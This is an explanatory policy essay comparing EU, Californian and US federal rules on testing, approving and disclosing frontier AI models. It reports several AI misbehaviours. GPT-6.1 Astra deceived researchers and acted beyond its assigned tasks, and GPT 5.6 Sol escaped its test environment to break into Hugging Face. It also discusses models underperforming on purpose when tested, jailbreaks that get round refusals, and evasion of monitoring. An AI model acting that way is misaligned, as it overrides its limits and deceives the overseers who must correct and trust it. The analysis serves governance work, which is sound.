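The main difference between the two systems is that the state laws mostly hold a developer to its own stated procedure, while Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate the risks. A company that honestly describes a poor procedure and follows it has complied with the state laws, but it could still be in breach of Article 55.

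Article 55 is less than a page long and gives no method for complying with it. The voluntary Code of Practice supplies one, and a company that does not sign the Code has to show the Commission that it complies with the article by "alternative adequate means". The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that independent experts wrote the Code, and that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies can rely on the Code until a formal European standard is ready. A company that follows such a standard will be legally presumed to comply, a presumption that Article 55 does not extend to companies that follow the Code.

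By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies it covers. Its chairs drafted it on the assumption that it would cover 5 to 15 providers worldwide, and many of the smaller signatories have probably never had to follow it.

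### The Code's procedure

As in California, the procedure begins with a framework, but the deadline is tied to training. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has crossed, or will cross, the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before release. Because the company has two weeks to notify the Commission, it may need a finished framework about six weeks after settling its training plan, possibly while the model is still in training. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

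**Identifying the risks.** The company lists the systemic risks that its model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The list always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The cyberattack category includes making such attacks easier for criminals, so it would cover the human-directed hospital attack that falls outside California's definition. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

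To analyse the risks, the company gathers background information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate". Testers need access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because safeguards can make the model refuse a request and so hide what it is able to do. Testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out the model's abilities, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. The chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

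Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. A company can skip this if the new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that has been through the whole process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

**Deciding whether the risks are acceptable.** The company divides each risk into tiers, defined by what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities. It explains which tiers it would accept and with what safeguards. It then compares its model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin in case tests missed something, abilities improve later or safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not go ahead. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add mitigations, and repeat the assessment.

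Companies must mitigate the risks with safeguards that hold up against people trying to defeat them, for example with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. The chapter also requires security that can withstand, at a minimum, about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and good attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Companies must also plan for insiders, and the chapter counts the AI model as a possible insider. A company can skip the security measures if a more capable model is already free to download, since a thief would have no reason to steal the weaker one.

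By the time it releases a model, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge for themselves what the scores mean. A company acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report every six months.

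Companies choose the tiers under the Code too, but the EU has a regulator that can read their reasoning, ask for more and reject it. Judging that reasoning requires staff who understand the tests. In the statement that accompanies the chapter, its chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, pay more for technical talent and recruit faster. They pointed out that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, had done much better at hiring. If the AI Office cannot tell a good justification from a bad one, the EU's system will work much like California's but require more paperwork.

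### Help with a biological weapon, under both systems

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help someone make a biological weapon. It runs a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. It recruits 100 volunteers with some training in biology and gives them a harmless task that needs similar skills. Half can use the internet, and the other half can also use the model with its safeguards switched off. Five of the 50 people in the first group succeed, and 15 of the 50 in the second. These figures are invented, but the design is common.

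The model has tripled the success rate, from 10% to 30%. Suppose the company's framework requires extra safeguards only if a model at least quadruples the success rate.

In California, the company has tested its model and found that it falls below the company's published threshold. Unless the framework calls for a safety margin, the company can release the model without extra safeguards, as long as it publishes a summary of the assessment. If the framework had set a twofold threshold, the same release would break the law. California's attorney general might argue that a fourfold threshold is too high to identify dangerous capabilities, but that argument has little support in the statute.

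Under the Code, the company would have more trouble. With groups this small, a standard 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1.2-fold to 7.6-fold, so the study cannot rule out a fourfold increase. The company has to allow for that uncertainty in its safety margin. It must also consider whether its volunteers got as much out of the model as a determined attacker would over several months, and justify to the AI Office its view that any increase below fourfold is acceptable. The company would probably add a filter on biology questions, test whether people can get past it, and assess the model again.

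| | California SB 53 | EU, for a company following the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to consider biological weapons? | Yes, if the risk is foreseeable and material | Yes, for every model with systemic risk |
| Who sets the threshold? | The company | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| Who tests the model? | Whoever the framework names | The company and, with two exceptions, independent evaluators |
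| What follows from a threefold increase, when the threshold is fourfold? | No further safeguards, unless the framework has a safety margin | Probably further safeguards, because of the margin |
| What if the risk is too high? | The company does what its framework provides | No release until the company has made the risk acceptable |

A good framework written for California could contain everything in the right-hand column. A company that has signed the Code will probably run one set of tests for both places, which would let Californians benefit from the EU's stricter rules. The left-hand column lists what a company would still have to do if it stayed out of the European market.

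### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a major model that "didn't quite meet the bar" the company had set for safety, as reported by Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The launch had been planned for October. The company had expected a large improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks that the model carries out without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which summarises a report in The Wall Street Journal. In testing, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported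 what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

This is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a launch that the company badly wanted, but weaker evidence for the state laws. Both evaluations measured the model's behavior, while SB 53 calls for thresholds based on a model's capabilities. Releasing the model would have breached SB 53 only if OpenAI had promised in its framework to hold back a model with such results.

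The Code, which OpenAI has signed, comes closer to covering the case. It lists a tendency to deceive and a failure to follow human intentions among the sources of systemic risk, and it requires every company to assess four risks, including loss of control. Poor results on these two evaluations would be one factor in the company's decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is also a limited test. It would detect a drop in honesty, but a model exactly as deceptive as the last and far more capable would pass, even though it could do more damage. Employees may also still use a model that the company withholds from customers. If GPT-6.1 Astra counts as a frontier model and OpenAI's staff use it, the company still has to manage the resulting risk of catastrophe under its California framework.

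### Whether a company can loosen its own rules

The obvious objection is that a company can change rules it wrote itself. A developer whose new model is about to cross a threshold could raise the threshold, and would be most tempted to do so when a competitor has just released a similar model.

California requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Journalists, employees and rival companies can then compare the two versions, and a company that weakened its biology threshold a week before a launch would have to explain why. But the 30 days run from the change, so a company could raise a threshold on the first of the month, release the model on the tenth and publish the justification on the thirtieth. It would have to summarise its risk assessment at release, so an attentive reader might notice the change earlier.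 Nobody has to approve the justification, and the law does not set a standard for a good one, so saying that competitors have already released similar models would probably be enough.

Companies also face penalties for breaching their own frameworks and for making materially false or misleading statements about following them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that wants to break one of its rules therefore has to change it openly first or risk a penalty. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that has to write a framework. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The penalties also give a company's lawyers a reason to make its promises too vague to breach, for example by replacing "we will not release" with "we will consider whether to release". New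 York's law partly counters this by requiring frameworks to be detailed.

The Code makes it harder to weaken the substance of a framework. A framework must stay at least at the state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research and practice, so companies could not lower the standard simply by all weakening their frameworks. Companies must log what changed in each update and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five working days. At least once a year, they must also check whether the framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it. The public sees less than in California, however, because companies have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where that is necessary to deal with systemic risk.

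Some loosening is reasonable, because companies set many of these thresholds before anyone had good tests, and some will turn out to be too strict. If the law allowed companies only to tighten their thresholds, a sensible company would start with the loosest one it could defend and stay there. It is better to let companies revise their rules and have someone outside the company judge the reasons before the new model is released. The EU has given that job to the AI Office, at least formally. In the three states, it is left to anyone who reads the new version.

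## Government testing and the power to stop a release

None of the three state laws requires government officials to test a model before its release. The EU's AI Office receives a company's safety report by release day but does not have to approve it. The US federal government has gone further than the states or the EU, using two executive orders, a framework it will not publish and, once, export law, rather than a statute written for the purpose.

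### The reporting duty of 2023

Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, a company using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to notify the government and share the results of its adversarial tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not give the government power to stop a release, even if the tests went badly.

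The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, said that worries about discrimination and lost jobs had driven the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), although its testing and reporting rules rested on a defence law, the Defense Production Act. The order's opening does list fraud, discrimination, disinformation and harm to workers before national security. But the reporting duty covered only models that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, so the criticism applies better to the rest of the order.

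The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) justified Trump's revocation of the order by saying that it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Some testing continued under agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised NIST, the federal standards agency, access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

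### The order of June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a wider testing scheme, which is also voluntary. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped it in May.

The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out a three-step scheme. First, agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's ability at hacking and related tasks, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals-intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered. Second, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Third, the two sides choose "trusted partners" to receive the model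 early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use it to strengthen their defences before attackers have it.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports tend to describe them as the last month before public release. If a company plans to give a model to banks and utilities on 15 November and to everyone on 1 December, the government's access could start on 16 October, more than six weeks before the public launch.

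Thirty days is still short, since it contains only 21 or 22 working days, barely more than the minimum that the EU's Code suggests for most evaluations. Officials who found a worrying result would have little time to test the company's fix. The Congressional Research Service lists the length of the review as a possible gap in the scheme, along with the risks that companies will decline to take part and that the definition of covered models may be too narrow. The order also provides no new money.

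Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, "preclearance" or permits for new models. The NSA's designation of a model as covered therefore creates no duty under the order, and a company could release the model the same day it learned of the designation. But the disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

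### The directive to Anthropic

On 12 June the department told Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had launched Fable 5 for general use only days before. It shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

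Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak. According to Cyber Daily, the company said it had received only "verbal evidence" of one potential jailbreak. In a statement carried by LBC, it also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could not check its account against the government's because the government did not publish its letter or its reasons.

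The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one so broadly, and these models had not been under export controls before. If this reading is right, the government imposed a licensing requirement on two AI models ten days after issuing an order that disclaimed one. The two actions are legally consistent because the licensing power came from a different law.

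### The August framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, and officials briefed companies the next day. Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. It does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and expressly does not restrict them after release. In September, sources told Axios that companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling companies that they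 would know when they were making a frontier model.

Fortune (2026) reported that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, so they test roughly what customers will get, including the safeguards. But by then the company's own staff may have used the model for months, and the company has set a launch date and has a strong reason to resist any change. The safeguards may also hide some of what the model can do.

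### How voluntary the review is

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), who write the AI policy newsletter Transformer, go furthest in doubting that the scheme is voluntary. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, they say a bill requiring government approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. The Next Web similarly calls the combination of classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview a de facto gate. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) is more cautious, describing the order as voluntary in form but noting how much institutional machinery it builds.

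Companies have reasons to take part. One source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Since June, every developer has also known that the Commerce Department can force a model offline within hours, and showing officials the model before release is an easy way to reduce that risk.

But the public evidence does not show that companies wait for permission. The directive to Anthropic came before the framework existed and concerned models already on the market. OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. Neither officials nor companies have had to disclose any request to delay or change a model during a review. The present arrangement looks more like advance notice backed by a threat than approval. It is looser than a licence because a company can release a model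 without an answer from officials. It is also less predictable, since a licensing law would normally tell the company what standard to meet and how to appeal.

### Three proposals in Congress

Three main proposals in Congress would write federal testing into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

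The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. That version covered companies based on their spending on AI research and development, which its supporters said would spare smaller developers. It relied on private assessors and replaced state laws on catastrophic risk with a national standard. One co-sponsor, Scott Peters, praised its "clear, uniform" standards in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

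Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would override state laws immediately and permanently, while the private assessors would take years to get established. In the meantime, companies would have had neither state rules nor working federal ones. The group also complained that developers would still decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. The revised version addresses both complaints by no longer overriding stronger state laws and by letting the government block a model. But it still has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

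The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, is a licensing law that would bar companies from releasing an advanced model without approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The comparison below follows Hashim and colleagues.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
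|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What must happen before release? | No licence needed | The government must approve the model | The model must pass through testing and meet federal standards |
| Who can block a model? | The federal government | The federal government, including by refusing approval | The commerce secretary |
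| Are there binding federal safety standards? | No | The model must qualify for approval | Yes |
| What happens to stronger state laws? | They stay in force | They stay in force | They stay in force |

The last row is a change from September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were then discussing a bill with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but that it would have overridden state laws. In a letter to the Senate that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding standards that states could add to. The SAFE sponsors accepted this approach. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". California could therefore keep its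 publication rules, and New York could restore the ban on unreasonably risky releases that it dropped in March.

SAFE also requires testing before a company deploys a model internally, which would cover the months of staff use that a check at release misses. But a model can be dangerous even earlier, during testing. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol recently escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rules about release or internal deployment would not necessarily prevent this, but evaluators based inside the company could at least check that the test environment was secure.

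**How dangerous a model must be.** The government's power to block a release under these bills depends heavily on the standard for using it. SAFE would let the commerce secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and its sponsors also want an emergency power for "serious and immediate danger". A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would set a much higher threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on a scale that counts as catastrophic under California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

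Anthropic's standard would be hard to apply because it requires the danger to be "imminent". If tests showed that a model could guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen, but that the work would take eight months, the danger would be serious and foreseeable. A company's lawyers could still reasonably argue that it was not imminent on release day. Under SAFE, the model could fail a safety standard without anyone having to predict when an attack would come. The government would also have struggled to justify the June directive under Anthropic's standard if its evidence was a single jailbreak. This supports the complaint by Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic would reply that the current power is too easy to use. In June it said that the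 government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Limits on the pace of AI development

SAFE covers more than individual releases. It is the first of these bills to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the work further. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, could require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and could limit the inputs to development.

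A limit on inputs might cap the computing power a company uses for training, or the number of AI agents it runs as researchers. Inspectors can count these, but a company could still speed up its progress by finding better algorithms, a problem that also weakens compute thresholds. A limit on capabilities would cover those gains, but it would require an agreed measure of capability. A company also could not be sure how capable a model would become until it had done at least part of the training run.

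CAISI could also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. How much an oversight rule slowed research would depend on the level CAISI chose. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI agents that each propose ten experiments a day, and a person must spend ten minutes on every proposal before it runs. One reviewer could handle 48 proposals in an eight-hour day, so the company would need about 208 reviewers. If it had only 50, it would have to cut its experiments by about three-quarters. A rule requiring one person to glance at a daily summary would barely slow it down.

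These provisions have some support inside the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. But the effort they asked for is international, and a limit that binds only American companies would let foreign competitors catch up. The SAFE draft would let CAISI impose limits without requiring it to, so a cautious agency could wait for other countries. A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research.

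The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately under SAFE, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, the limits on pace could not apply until mid-2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

### The case for approval before release

Fines and incident reports come after the harm. That is good enough for most products, but a dangerous model can do irreversible damage on its first day, because someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen only needs to get them once. If the company has published the weights, nobody can recall them, because copies will be on thousands of computers. Anyone with modest skills can then retrain the model to ignore its safeguards.

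The argument for a licence is weaker for a model that customers reach over the internet, because the developer can switch it off. Anthropic switched off two such models on the day of the government's directive. A power to block models after release would achieve much of what a licence would, although it would not undo any harm done before someone noticed the problem.

By this logic, open models need a check before release more than any others, yet the August framework leaves them out. The best defence of the exclusion is that a voluntary scheme has little influence over foreign developers, some of whom publish their weights. Axios' source said, "China doesn't care about that." That would make an American rule incomplete, but it doesn't justify leaving out American companies, which can publish weights too.

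The value of requiring approval also depends on how good the tests are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a month's delay costs a company and its customers $500 million, and that releasing a dangerous model would do $50 billion in harm. If the review caught every dangerous model, it would break even when one model in a hundred was dangerous. If it caught only half of them, it would break even when one in fifty was dangerous. Supporters of licensing should therefore care as much about the quality of the testers as about the legal power to block a release.

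### The case against it

Delay harms safety as well as costing money. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that cybersecurity and technology companies were frustrated at losing the models after the June directive. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, accepted that the models' hacking abilities were a legitimate concern but warned against cutting off defenders. Early access for trusted partners would reduce this harm, and a statutory deadline would limit it.

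Lawmakers who set a deadline for reviewing models must also decide what happens if the reviewers miss it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI, pointed out that developers could release their models if CAISI did not finish in time, and that CAISI could not block a release in any case. The strictness of such a review depends on staffing. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, a staff shortage would block new models.

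Expertise is scarce for the reasons the chairs of the EU's safety code gave when they asked for more and better-paid technical staff. But the institute counts only about five frontier laboratories, and suggests that a government team could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. Private assessors would also depend on the companies for future business. Anthropic's draft lets the laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. This prevents them from paying for a favorable result, but the evaluators could still want to be hired again. SAFE's government evaluators would avoid this problem, if CAISI could recruit them.

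**Incumbents** may gain if customers come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. Smaller and open-source developers told Fortune that they feared this. Requiring a licence only from companies that spend heavily on AI research would spare most small firms the paperwork. The July FRONTIER Act would have limited its duties in the same way. The August framework's secrecy is a separate problem. Before the August briefing, Semafor noted that companies not included in it might have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read. Publishing the procedure and keeping only the hacking tests secret would remove much of the advantage held by the companies that were included.

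The most serious worry is that a government could misuse this power for political ends. The Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling the company out again in June. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, criticised an "ad hoc approach where decisions are made by political appointees", according to Digital Health Insights. Supporters of a licensing law can fairly reply that these events happened without such a law. A statute could require published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal, none of which Anthropic is known to have had.

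A licence would still give officials a new kind of leverage, because they could hurt a company by not acting on its application. With a power to block, they have to issue an order and may have to justify it in court. That is a good reason to prefer a power to block for models that stay on the developer's servers, with mandatory testing beforehand so that officials know when to use it. Requiring approval before release is easier to justify for open weights, because an order issued afterwards would come too late.

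## What must be published about a model

The EU has separate disclosure duties for three audiences that want different information about a model. A novelist wants to know whether her books were in the training data. A regulator wants to know how much computation the training took and what the safety tests found. A firm building a note-taker for hospitals wants to know which languages the model handles and how long a document it can read. California, by contrast, mainly requires developers to disclose information to the public.

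| Audience | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Summary of training content | Transparency report; safety framework |
| The regulator | Technical documentation on request; a safety report if the model has systemic risk | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports |
| Companies that build on the model | Information on its capabilities and limits | No separate duty |

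Europeans therefore have a right to learn something about a model's data but little about its dangers, while SB 53's reports give readers some information about the dangers but little about the data.

### The four duties in Article 53

Every provider of a general-purpose model has the four duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*, unless the open-source exemption applies.

The provider must draw up technical documentation that describes how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The Act's annexes also require details such as the model's size, training compute and energy use. The provider must keep the documentation up to date, but has to hand it over only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

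The provider must give companies that plan to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. For example, a firm selling a hiring tool has to document how the tool works, which is difficult if the firm knows nothing about the underlying model. The provider can still protect its trade secrets.

The Code of Practice's transparency chapter includes a form for both sets of information. A company that follows the chapter must have this information ready when it puts the model on the market, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). It must also publish contact details, answer builders' requests for further necessary information within 14 days except in unusual circumstances, and keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. The chapter encourages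 companies to consider publishing some of the information but does not require them to. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for builders, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

**Providers must have a copyright policy.** EU law generally lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved that right. The policy must cover how the provider will find and respect these reservations. Under the Code's copyright chapter, a signatory's crawlers, the programs that download web pages automatically, must not get round paywalls. They must obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that crawlers should leave alone, and avoid sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright. The signatory must also name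 a contact for complaints and try to stop its model from reproducing protected works. Article 53 requires the policy but not its publication.

**The training-content summary** is the only one of Article 53's four documents that a provider must publish. The first section of the Commission's six-page template covers the provider, the model and the broad types of data. The second covers the data sources: public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data (text or images that another model generated) and anything else. In the third, the provider explains how it respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content.

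A provider must post the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the day of release, according to Slaughter and May. A company that refines someone else's model must name the original model but disclose only the data it used for refining, as Pinsent Masons explains. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish theirs. If they can't recover some of the information, the European Commission expects them to identify the gap and justify it in the summary.

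The Act asks for a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training data, which describes sources rather than listing individual works. A novelist might learn that a company crawled a site that hosts her books, but not whether the books are in the training data. The Commission does not plan to audit the content itself, though it can act on complaints (WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*).

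### The open-source exemption

A provider does not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let anyone access, use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence that forbids commercial use would probably not qualify.

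Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties because anyone can download and test their models. They still owe the copyright policy and the public summary of training data, since nobody can get a list of training sources from the weights. The exemption also ends if the model poses systemic risk. An open model trained with 10^24 operations could qualify, while one trained with 2 × 10^25 under the same licence would need the full documentation unless the Commission accepted that it posed no such risk.

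### California's transparency report

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must contain:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
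- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A small developer could fit all of this on one page without mentioning danger. Large frontier developers must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their safety framework, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow the framework for that model.

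Neither list includes training compute, so a reader can't tell from a report whether training took more than 10^26 operations, and therefore whether the law required the report.

Developers can put the information in a system card, the long technical document that many of them already publish with a new model.

**Redactions.** A developer can remove what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. For example, a company might remove the name of a pathogen from a test result and state that it did so for public safety. Nobody approves redactions in advance, and the company does not have to send the full text to the state. The five-year rule matters mainly in an investigation, because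 the law requires the company to still have the original.

**False statements.** SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban is not limited to the transparency report, so it could apply to a blog post or an executive's interview. Its wording covers exaggerating a danger as well as hiding one.

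The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect a developer that makes an honest error in a test. A harder case would be a developer that writes "outside experts tested the model for biological risk" when one firm had two days to test a version that refused most of its questions. The statement is literally true, but a reader would probably think the testing was much more thorough than it was.

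**Internal use.** The public gets less information about models that only the company's staff use, because developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model. Large developers send summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services, but these are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that even the recipients may be unable to check such reports without access to the models and the systems around them. But it argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, and that they could publish redacted versions at little extra cost. The claim about incentives is doubtful if an honest report might lead officials to restrict a model that the company depends on for its own research.

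New York and Illinois closely follow California's transparency report requirement. New York also makes large developers file a statement with its oversight office that identifies the company and its owners. This helps the state find out who is responsible for a model, but not what the model can do. In Illinois, the yearly audit will let an outsider compare a company's public statements with its internal records.

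### GPT-6 Astra's system card against California's list

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful test of the California list, assuming the model passed 10^26 operations. The comparison below uses the card's section headings up to and including "Preparedness".

| California's item | GPT-6 Astra's card | Can a reader verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Website | OpenAI published the card on its own site | Yes |
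| Way to contact the developer | No heading | Yes, by writing to the company |
| Release date | The card is dated 3 September 2026 | Yes |
| Languages | No heading | Mostly, by trying them |
| Kinds of output | No heading | Yes, by using the model |
| Intended uses | No heading | Only by comparing them with OpenAI's marketing |
| Restrictions on use | No heading | Yes, by reading OpenAI's terms |
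| Assessments of catastrophic risk | "Preparedness" section | Partly |
| Results of the assessments | OpenAI rated the model "critical" for hacking | Rarely |
| Outside evaluators' involvement | Sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Yes, if the evaluators publish their own accounts |
| Other steps under the framework | A section on internal deployment may cover some | Rarely |

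The missing headings are a small problem, because the information may appear under another heading or elsewhere on OpenAI's site. However, SB 53 requires one report "containing all" of the items and does not mention spreading them over several pages.

The risk assessments matter more. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for the four risks on the EU Code's list, including hacking and loss of control, and to place the model in one of three tiers for each. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such tiers for GPT-6 Astra or the two GPT-5.6 releases before it. The group alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

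OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. This is a reasonable answer for hacking, which both frameworks cover, but a poor one for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. The card includes many relevant tests, such as whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives its users or evades monitoring. OpenAI seems to have published much of the evidence but not the conclusion it had promised to draw from it, and under its framework the safeguards the model needs depend on that conclusion.

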